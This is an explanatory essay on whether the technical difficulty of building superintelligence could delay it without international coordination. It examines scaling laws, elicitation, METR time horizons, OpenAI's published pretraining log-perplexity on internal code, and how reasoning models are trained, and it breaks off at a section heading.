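# Whether technical difficulty could delay superintelligence without international coordination

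## What it would mean for superintelligence to be too hard to build soon

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, requiring AI only to match skilled humans across most cognitive tasks. Many of the largest AI organisations now aim to build AGI within the next decade. Some people who worry about what comes after AGI want states to agree to slow or halt development, so that safety research, laws and institutions have time to catch up. One reply, the difficulty argument, is that no such agreement is necessary because superintelligence is so hard to build that the world will have that time anyway.

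Dates for these systems mean little without definitions, which vary considerably. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) requires performance above at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The DeepMind report requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An AI that only beat the best individual in every field would not meet that standard, though it would be a superintelligence in the more usual sense. Someone can therefore consistently believe that superintelligence on DeepMind's definition is decades off and still expect, much sooner,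 a system powerful enough to worry about.

### How developers build a current system

Developers build chatbots and coding agents in stages, and much of the dispute about difficulty is about which stages can still be improved.

Developers start with pretraining, in which they gather an enormous dataset of text and code and adjust the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until it gets good at predicting the next piece of the data. The result is a base model. Its log-perplexity, or loss, measures how badly it predicts text or code that the developers held out of training, so lower is better. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, treats pretraining as the most important stage in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. In his view, the field's many other methods mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

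Post-training covers all the training that follows. At first, it mostly consisted of people rewarding answers they liked. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that developers increasingly give the model coding or mathematics problems, check its answers automatically, reward the successes and let it try again. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it works best where an answer is clearly right or wrong.

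After training, the parameters stay fixed, but developers can still improve the model's performance. They can use more inference compute, letting it reason longer or try a problem many times. They can also build a better harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act over many steps. When a coding agent fixes a bug, for example, most of its knowledge of code comes from pretraining, and post-training makes it better at using that knowledge to write a working fix. Inference compute determines how long it can search for the bug, and the harness lets it open the files and run the tests.

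Pretraining has a regularity that matters a great deal for forecasts. Loss falls roughly as a power of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training. In its simplest form this scaling law is

L = a · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and α are constants that researchers fit to data. Suppose, purely for illustration, that α is 0.05 and that a training run today reaches a loss of 1.00. Ten times the compute would bring the loss to about 0.89, a hundred times to 0.79, and a thousand times to 0.71. Each step cuts the loss by the same 11% and multiplies the bill by ten. Halving the loss would take 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much.

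Progress need not slow to a crawl, because the inputs have been multiplying too. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows about 1.5-fold a year, investment in hardware 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency (how little compute developers need for a fixed level of capability) about threefold. Together these multiply what they call effective compute roughly tenfold a year, so at that pace the tenfold step in the example takes about one year. A scaling law shows how much compute a given fall in loss requires, but not how many such falls separate today's models from superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities will grow linearly, exponentially, or somewhere in between as effective compute grows exponentially.

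### The premises of the difficulty argument

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Even if nobody holds back, superintelligence is at least D years away.
2. The world needs fewer than D years to get ready for it.
3. In the meantime, an agreement would do no useful work.

If all three hold, nobody needs an international agreement to gain time.

The D in the first premise is a lower bound, not a best guess. A forecaster whose median date is twenty years away, but who sees a one-in-five chance of superintelligence within five, can't use twenty for D, because she herself thinks that premise might be badly wrong. The premise must also hold "even if nobody holds back." Genewein and colleagues list deliberate slowdown, through regulation or a public backlash, among the possible bottlenecks. That is reasonable in a forecast, but a forecast that includes it can't support the first premise,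 because the argument would then rely on the restraint that is supposed to be unnecessary.

How much time the world needs is harder to estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that faster technology does little to speed up human deliberation or institutional schedules. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a key US meeting on authorising the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the regulator had to give 15 days' notice. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect AI that can substitute for human researchers to compress decades of technological development into years or months. If that happens near the end of the D years, most of the wait will have been uneventful and the hardest decisions will come close together at the end, so a long wait would not guarantee a long period of useful preparation. They think some remedies, such as agreements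 to share power or the reform of slow institutions, are feasible only before that final period begins.

The third premise does not follow from the other two. States need time to negotiate a treaty and work out how to verify it, so a government that is unsure about D might want the text ready early as insurance. A defender of the difficulty argument can reply, with some force, that early restrictions have drawbacks and that nobody yet knows which ingredients of superintelligence a treaty should restrict. Even if the difficulty argument fails, that would not show that any agreement would work.

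### Four things "hard" can mean

People who call superintelligence hard to build may have quite different obstacles in mind, and the delays that follow from them differ too.

Superintelligence may cost too much to build soon. Developers may know roughly what to do, but under the scaling law their needs could grow faster than they can raise money or obtain chips and electricity. Such a delay would be gradual and fairly easy to foresee, but it would also shrink over time. If hardware and algorithms keep improving at the rates above, the cost of training a system to a given capability falls about 4.5-fold a year, so a training run that is a thousand times too expensive today would fit the same budget in under five years. Costs would fall for every developer, so others may soon follow the first to build superintelligence.

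The field may also lack an idea it needs to build superintelligence. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, denies that scaling language models alone will lead to human-level AI, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, describes the field as back in an "age of research". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks there is about a 50% chance that one or two big ideas needed for AGI are still missing. Transformer, which collects these views, also notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will soon stop working. Nobody can predict how long a missing idea would delay superintelligence, because someone might find it next spring or in thirty years. Chips, data and trained models would accumulate in the meantime, so developers would already have the resources to exploit the idea when it was found, and a long delay could end abruptly.

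A third possibility is that some steps are slow no matter how much anyone spends. Factories take time to make better chips. Genewein and colleagues observe that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. These delays set a minimum duration that no single insight can remove, but that minimum may be short. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow or expensive experiments to hold back drug development and high-energy physics far more than mathematics or computer science, and most AI research, apart from training runs and chip-making, looks more like computer science.

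Finally, superintelligence may be impossible, in which case D is infinite and the argument succeeds. The case for this view is weak. Physics and complexity theory do limit what any machine can do, but Genewein and colleagues find no reason to think those limits are near human intelligence. Developers can copy software exactly, run it faster and pool what the copies learn. Even if each system stalled at human level, perhaps because it learned only human concepts, its owners could run millions of copies at once.

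Some obstacles don't fit neatly under one of these headings. For example, some researchers estimate that developers will run out of high-quality text later this decade. If models can generate good training data for their successors, developers can overcome the shortage by spending more on compute. But if training on such data degrades the models, as some experiments with naive versions of the method suggest, researchers may need a new idea.

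### Scaling and elicitation

A developer can get a more capable system in two ways. One is further scaling, in which a larger pretraining run yields a better base model. The other is elicitation, which means getting an existing model to show more of what it can do through post-training, prompting, inference compute or a better harness. An overhang is capability that existing models or hardware could deliver but that nobody has yet drawn out.

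Elicitation has contributed substantially to recent progress. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the year's striking gains on mathematics and science tests had come largely without larger training runs. They took this as a sign that developers still have clever techniques to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training enhancements amount to a threefold gain in efficiency every year, on top of gains from pretraining.

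The balance between the two routes affects how soon superintelligence could come. If progress depends on ever larger training runs, every difficulty in financing and powering data centres postpones superintelligence, which supports the difficulty argument. If elicitation is enough, capability could rise quickly on hardware and base models that companies already own, and a pause in data centre construction would delay superintelligence much less than it appears to.

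It also affects what an agreement would have to restrict. The largest training runs need many specialised chips and a great deal of electricity in known places, so inspectors could in principle find them and governments could cap them. A research team that improves a harness, or finds a better way to train an existing model to reason, leaves far fewer traces. This route leaves the least time and is also harder to write a treaty about. An agreement that covered it would have to restrict post-training, inference or research itself, and would come too late for any model whose parameters were already in wide circulation.

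The two routes overlap. Genewein and colleagues report that over the past year the later stages of training have started to use as much compute as pretraining, and even more. A cap on compute would therefore limit some elicitation, though by no means all of it. A better base model also gives developers more capabilities to elicit.

### Where capabilities stood in late 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of language-model performance from the research group Epoch AI, is often cited in arguments about the pace of progress. Epoch estimates that the index has risen 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own internal version, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. The versions and periods differ, so the two figures don't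 establish that progress has accelerated. More than one company has contributed to the rise. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, so a point gained this year needn't represent the same improvement as a point gained in 2024. A steady climb on the index is decent evidence against a stall, but much weaker evidence for any particular arrival date.

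The other measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they typically take human experts. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's figures for software tasks: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

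METR itself warned against relying on the latest of these values. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. To measure a model's ability, evaluators need some tasks that it can do and some that it can't, and few tasks remained that the strongest models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the test suite contained few very long tasks, and that METR had guessed the human completion time for many of those instead of measuring it. When Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours in the spring, METR again cautioned that measurements at that length were noisy.

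In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks of about a human working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* had found the same pace early in the year and predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. If the second-hand figure is right, the slowdown hasn't come yet.

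Results from ordinary research work are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October its agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A model with a benchmark horizon of a working week should do far better on tasks this short. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers, and that the gap between forecasts and real use is widening. He is surely right that agents do worse on real work than benchmarks suggest. How fast they are improving at it is less clear, since OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed the mix of work they give agents as the models improved.

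METR's update also included tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI research involves designing evaluations and choosing which directions to pursue. The success of a research direction is slow to confirm, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such choices. More training of the current kind may bring models up to human level on these tasks, or that may require one of the ideas that LeCun and Sutskever think the field still lacks.

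## OpenAI's measurements of its base models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Benchmark scores and time horizons depend on the base model, the post-training and the harness together, so a rise in either doesn't show whether pretraining is still improving. Outsiders long had to guess, because the leading laboratories treated their pretraining losses as trade secrets. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a series of its own losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pachocki concedes in the paper that competitors can now see more clearly where the company stands, but he published the figures because he wants developers to agree on common safety limits based partly on this metric.

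### Predicting OpenAI's own code

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that the test text is code from OpenAI's internal codebase. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that OpenAI keeps out of training. Private code has an advantage over text from the public web, which tends to end up in training data. A model that has memorised a passage will predict it very well without understanding it.

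A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token in the test set, the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The calculation, as explained by Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(next token | preceding tokens)

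where N is the number of tokens. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose between two equally likely tokens.

The conversions below assume that OpenAI's chart uses natural logarithms. This is Raschka's interpretation of the chart, and it is also the usual convention for cross-entropy loss, which Pachocki treats as the same quantity as the one charted. If OpenAI had used logarithms to base 2, GPT-3.5's perplexity would be 1.99 rather than 2.69.

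Pachocki gives values for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a later model that began to resolve open problems in mathematics. He also gives a range in which he expects further surprises. Microsoft then ran its own base model on the same code, with OpenAI's permission. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi, includes the result. The table's last column gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that each model assigned to the correct token.

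| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| Model that began resolving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range that Pachocki expects next | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50 to 51% |

These small differences compound, because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the average token about 1.16 times as probable, which makes the correct text of a 100-token function roughly 3.3 million times as probable.

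Many tokens in a program are easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or the second half of a variable name. Harder tokens depend on what the program is for. Predicting them can require working out which quantity to compare, what the function should return, or whether the programmer remembered to handle an empty list. As models improve, they have less room to improve on the easy tokens, so further reductions in loss must come increasingly from the harder ones. This is the intuition behind treating prediction as a measure of intelligence.

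Pachocki also matches losses to abilities. GPT-3.5 could converse fluently, GPT-4 could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning (writing out intermediate steps), and models with losses below 0.8 brought what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He stresses that nobody could have been sure beforehand that those abilities would appear at those losses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, says in a comment that thezvi reproduces that no one on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which losses. Nobody knows which abilities will appear at lower losses either, so the series can show whether base models are improving but can't establish the minimum number of years that the difficulty argument needs.

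### Flat from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, then a steep fall

On thezvi's reading of the chart, the loss changed little between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. The exception is GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, which scores about as well as GPT-5.5, released more than a year after it. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026 and was far lower by GPT-6.2. An internal OpenAI model scores better still.

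thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. METR's time horizons fit this well. They grew 45-fold between GPT-4 and GPT-5, while the loss of OpenAI's mainstream base models hardly moved. If base models of roughly constant quality can support that much improvement, elicitation can go a long way without bigger pretraining runs.

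That conclusion is probably a little too strong, because pretraining can improve while the loss stays flat. A developer that finds a more efficient method can use it to lower the loss, or to train a smaller model that has the same loss and costs less to run. Developers seem to have often chosen the smaller model in 2024. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, a December 2024 article in Understanding AI, notes that Google's small Gemini 2.0 Flash outperformed the mid-sized Gemini 1.5 Pro on key benchmarks, according to Google, and that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude 3.5 Sonnet had beaten its previous top model on several tests. Post-training also contributed to those gains, but cheaper models of the same quality help elicitation either way, because the savings can pay for more inference compute.

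The 2026 measurements count against the conclusion, drawn from the earlier flat years, that pretraining was exhausted. Raschka, who argued throughout 2025 that pretraining was not plateauing, thinks it had only become boring compared with reinforcement learning and harnesses, which got most of the attention.

It is harder to tell how much the lower loss contributed to the abilities of the 2026 models. Pachocki's best evidence comes from mathematics. OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and he says the groundbreaking results began once the company upgraded to the model at about 0.76. That long record of attempts makes it less likely that earlier models could have done the same but were never given the problems. But a new OpenAI model differs from the last in much more than its base. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026, credits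 that system to years of bets across pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. thezvi accepts Pachocki's account but asks how much of the correlation arises because everything was improving at once.

OpenAI could settle this by giving an older base model the same post-training and harness as the new one and testing it on the same problems. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 is a very rough substitute. Their base models have similar losses, but GPT-5.5 is a much more capable system, so a great deal of the improvement must have come from outside the base model.

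### GPT-4.5 and the claims of a pretraining wall

While OpenAI's loss was flat, many people came to believe that pretraining had stopped yielding large improvements. Bloomberg and The Information reported in late 2024 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with recent large training runs. According to Understanding AI's summary of the reports, the next Gemini was falling short of Google's expectations and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus was behind schedule. Orion, OpenAI's intended successor to GPT-4, improved on its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

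That December, Sutskever gave the belief a theoretical basis in a talk at NeurIPS, the largest academic conference on machine learning. In *Nathan Lambert on the rise of "thinking" language models*, Dean Ball told Lee that Sutskever had said the pretraining era was ending because developers had run out of internet data. Lambert, who leads post-training at the Allen Institute for AI, corrected him: Sutskever had spoken of the end of pretraining "as we know it", which Lambert took to mean the end of the rapid scaling that the internet had made possible. This narrower claim leaves room for growth from other kinds of data.

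The research firm SemiAnalysis disputed the reports of disappointing results. Understanding AI relays its account that Claude 3.5 Opus trained well and improved with scale as it should, and that Anthropic kept it in-house and used it to generate synthetic training data and to help reward a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's prices make this plausible, since it charged $75 per million output tokens for its older Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company has little reason to release a large model if it can move most of that model's ability into one that sells for a fifth of the price.

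OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned users that it was giant and expensive and wouldn't dominate benchmarks. OpenAI charged developers 30 times as much per input token as for GPT-4o. Sceptics took GPT-4.5's muted reception as confirmation that scaling had reached its limit. GPT-5 followed in August. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was clearly the stronger system. This looked like good evidence that scaling up was no longer worthwhile.

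GPT-4.5 predicted held-out code noticeably better than GPT-4, and OpenAI's regular models took until 2026 to match it. This is evidence against a breakdown of the scaling law, which would have left the loss almost unchanged despite the much larger model. People were disappointed by how little extra usefulness they got for the price, but they were also comparing GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, with smaller models such as o1 that did. Epoch gave a similar explanation for GPT-5, that OpenAI could at that moment improve its product more by spending on post-training for a smaller model than by repeating a run the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch expected training compute to grow again with later models.

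Cost did hold base models back for a while. In early 2025, OpenAI could train a better base model but found it too expensive to build its main products on. Cost is the first of the obstacles that can make superintelligence hard, and in this case it faded within about a year, as expected. It did little to delay the systems people used, because developers found a cheaper way to improve them.

### What lowered the loss in 2026

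In a footnote to Pachocki's post, OpenAI attributes the fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. Pachocki expects that contribution to grow and warns of an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027.

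This attribution gives little weight to automation, but it groups research and compute together. They need to be separated to assess delay, because a shortage of chips, electricity or money would slow bigger training runs much more than it would slow the development of better methods.

Plotting loss against training compute would separate the effect of better methods from the effect of more compute. Under the illustrative scaling law from before, with an exponent of 0.05 and no lower limit on the loss, going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute if methods were held fixed. If the newer run used ten times as much compute as the older one, better methods must account for the remaining factor of about 3.7, but if it used 37 times as much, methods contributed nothing. Raschka says he would love to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without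 the compute figures, outsiders can't do this calculation with real numbers and have to take OpenAI's footnote on trust, even though the company is an interested party.

Data is a third possible cause. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, the podcaster Dwarkesh argues that AI systems have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data, and spent compute producing it, while the systems' ability to learn from a given amount of data has changed much less. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood. A frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many. He also points out that laggards catch up with the leaders within months, which would be surprising if progress depended on secret training tricks, since those are much harder for rivals to copy than data from a model's public outputs. Most of his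 examples concern reinforcement learning and expert demonstrations, so the argument applies less directly to a base model's loss.

It does apply to a loss measured on code. Raschka's example of unglamorous work that still improves pretraining is deciding how much code to include in the training mix. Raising that share should make a model better at predicting code, even with the same compute and algorithms, but may not make it better at biology or law. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to favour code in 2026, when coding agents were among its main products, so some of the fall in loss may come from training on a larger share of code.

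The series also covers only OpenAI. Google and Anthropic have not published comparable figures, and either may have improved its base models before 2026. If so, part of OpenAI's rapid improvement in 2026 was catching up, and the frontier improved more steadily than the chart suggests.

### Whether the shape is an artifact

The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it possible, noting that OpenAI admits it has only a little held-out data.

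One candidate is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and switched to the newer o200k with GPT-4o. thezvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this change. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) makes the general point that two models of identical capacity can show very different losses if their tokenizers differ. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text is cut into.

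Suppose the old tokenizer splits a file into 1,000 tokens and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and splits the same file into 950 tokens. An equally good model still has a total loss of 910, but its average is now 0.96, so it appears worse. A model that still averages 0.91 after the switch has a total loss of about 865, a real improvement of 5%.

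If the new tokenizer does produce fewer tokens on this code, and OpenAI did not correct for it, then the flat years were less flat than they look. Pretraining was improving while the change of units concealed it. The same change can't explain the fall in 2026, since it happened two years earlier. Microsoft provides some reassurance about the recent figures. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that MAI-2 Base has the same tokenizer as OpenAI's models and that its 0.819 is directly comparable, in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. To compare laboratories with different tokenizers, he suggests reporting bits per byte:

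bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

A file has the same number of bytes however a developer splits it up, so this measure removes the problem. OpenAI could resolve the question by republishing the whole series in those units.

The small test set adds less random error to comparisons between models than its size suggests, because every model predicts the same code and an unusually hard file raises the loss of all of them. Suppose the sample amounted to only 1,000 independent pieces of evidence, and the gap between two models varied across them with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the average gap would be about 0.016, roughly a tenth of the difference between 0.91 and 0.76. Noise of that size could produce or hide small movements between neighbouring models in the flat years, but it could not produce the 2026 fall.

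A small sample of one company's code can be unrepresentative, and adding more of the same code would not fix that. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built the *PALOMA* benchmark from many kinds of text because they did not want to assume that perplexity on one kind carries over to others. OpenAI's snapshot might favour newer models. If it contains recent code, models with recent training data may have been trained on text about libraries that did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-4. Their training data also includes more code written by AI agents, which may resemble some of what OpenAI's staff now commit. If several successive products shared an old base model and OpenAI then replaced it with one trained on much newer data, the result would be a flat line followed by a drop.

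Two of the results make it unlikely that this is the whole explanation. GPT-4.5 had older training data than any of the 2026 models, yet it scored about as well as GPT-5.5. It differed from its contemporaries mainly in size, so the measure responded to scale, as a sound measure of pretraining should. MAI-2 Base, which Microsoft trained, also did well on OpenAI's code, so a low loss there doesn't require anything peculiar to OpenAI's training. But MAI-2 Base is also recent, so its score can't rule out an advantage from newer data. The 2026 fall is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain, and the flat years are more doubtful than the fall.

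### The unknown floor and the blindness to reasoning

Some of the loss can never go away. Programmers make arbitrary choices, such as the wording of a comment or the name of a variable, and no amount of intelligence would let a model predict them all. Researchers therefore often add a constant to the scaling law:

L = E + a · C^(−α)

where E is the floor, the average unpredictability of the text itself. Mint's *Explained* lists the unknown value of this floor among the weaknesses that Pachocki himself acknowledges.

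How much a further fall in loss matters depends heavily on the floor, E. If E were zero, a fall from 0.76 to 0.69, in the middle of the range that Pachocki expects next, would remove about 9% of the loss that a better model could in principle eliminate. It would remove 27% if E were 0.5, and 44% if E were 0.6. Nobody outside OpenAI can estimate E from the published points, because that requires knowing the training compute behind each one. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know E either.

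He expects apparent progress to slow as models approach the floor, even as each small gain corresponds to a larger leap in intelligence. He may be right, but this makes the series hard to use as a test of whether progress is stalling. A flattening curve could mean that pretraining had run into trouble, or that models had learned nearly everything the data could teach them. Proponents of the difficulty argument couldn't rely on the flattening alone, and opponents couldn't dismiss it just by pointing to the floor, so both would have to look at what the models could do.

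A model's capabilities depend heavily on things that loss doesn't measure. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that a low score does not prove accuracy. O'Shei adds that the score doesn't show how an agent will behave with access to real tools. The largest omission is reasoning. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's capabilities without reducing its perplexity. The evaluator scores a single prediction for each token of the test code, and the model can't reason before making it. A base model that can solve a hard problem after an hour of reasoning therefore gets the same score as it would if it had never been trained to reason. For that reason, thezvi thinks the metric misses at least half the picture. A second plateau in OpenAI's loss would be weak evidence of a slowdown unless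 the returns to reasoning had also flattened.

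## Reasoning models: what further training drew out of similar base models

According to Pachocki, GPT-4's success with chain-of-thought reasoning led OpenAI to train that ability directly. The resulting reasoning models improved greatly while the loss of OpenAI's mainstream base models stayed nearly flat, so the reasoning models are a good test of how much elicitation can improve a model.

### How a base model becomes a reasoning model

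In each cycle of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes several attempts at each mathematics or coding problem, often eight in academic experiments. It writes out its reasoning before each final answer. A program gives correct attempts a reward of 1 and incorrect ones 0. The developer then adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely, and repeats the cycle with the updated model.

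A popular algorithm called GRPO sets the strength of each adjustment by comparing an attempt with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each success gets a weight of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

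Nobody has to demonstrate the reasoning. If checking a result by a second method tends to lead to correct answers, attempts that include such checks earn more reward, and the model comes to check more often. But the model must sometimes produce a correct answer for this to work, so the training depends heavily on what the model learned in pretraining.

Dwarkesh, in *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn*, explains this dependence in terms of information. Suppose a model gives the correct answer with probability p. Pretraining reveals the answer itself, which is worth −log₂ p bits. Reinforcement learning reveals only whether the attempt passed, which is worth at most

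H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 1/2, each is worth one bit. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of guessing the next one, and there the answer is worth 16.6 bits but a pass or fail only about 0.0002. A reasoning attempt can also run to tens of thousands of tokens before it earns a single verdict, whereas pretraining provides a signal at every token. Reinforcement learning is therefore a hopeless way to teach a model from scratch, but it becomes practical once pretraining has raised the success rate far enough.

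Longer reasoning helps because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain lets it do more in total. The model can also check or build on intermediate results it has already written. Toby Ord estimates that, in the first move from base models to reasoning models, training noticeably improved performance even when answers stayed the same length. The larger gain came from the model's new ability to make good use of chains about 30 times as long.

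A developer pays for training once, but for long chains of reasoning every time someone uses the model. An answer with 30 times as many tokens costs roughly 30 times as much, and Ord notes that the leading companies already spend more on running their models than on training them.

### o1, o3 and GPT-5

Newer models score far higher than these three, but OpenAI's charts of the three are still among the best public evidence on how reasoning improves with compute.

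OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of the model's accuracy on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but Ord worked out that each axis covered about a hundredfold increase. Over that range, more reinforcement learning raised accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and more inference compute raised it from about 20% to 80%. A chart from the later launch of o3 covered the training of both models and used another version of AIME. It showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute grew 10,000-fold.

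On ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for language models, o1 scored 25% to 32%, depending on how much compute it used. Months later, two versions of o3 scored 76% and 88%.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes it as a unified system that can respond quickly or think longer as needed. Ord concludes from OpenAI's charts that o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions.

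A reasoning model's score depends on how long it can think, so a single number per benchmark is incomplete. Noam Brown, a research scientist at OpenAI, makes this complaint about the industry's standard tables in No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026).

### Charts with a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI's o1 charts show performance rising in a straight line, but each equal step along the horizontal axis multiplies the compute. Ord explained why this is misleading in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). For example, a model might score 20% with $1 of compute per problem, 50% with $10 and 80% with $100. These scores form a straight line on such a chart, but the first 30-point gain costs an extra $9 and the second costs an extra $90, so the line would flatten on an ordinary axis.

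The ARC-AGI results came in a similar chart. The cheaper version of o3 used more than 10 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1, and the expensive version used more than 1,000 times as much. The expensive version cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for this benchmark. Because no version of o1 ran at the same cost as o3, the chart couldn't show how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from higher spending on inference.

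A straight line doesn't show that the reasoning is good. Ord points to *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 study that produced similar lines by brute force, running ordinary language models up to thousands of times on each problem and counting the best result. He guesses that o1 did better than brute force because it took so long to develop, but the published charts provide little evidence for that.

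A steeper line or a higher plateau would be better evidence. Ord's example is a METR chart of performance on machine learning research tasks, where people's scores rose much faster with extra time than the 2024 models' scores did. A curve that flattens early limits what a model can achieve even with an enormous budget. To become superintelligent through long reasoning, a model therefore needs a curve that keeps rising at budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's charts.

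### What ten times more training buys

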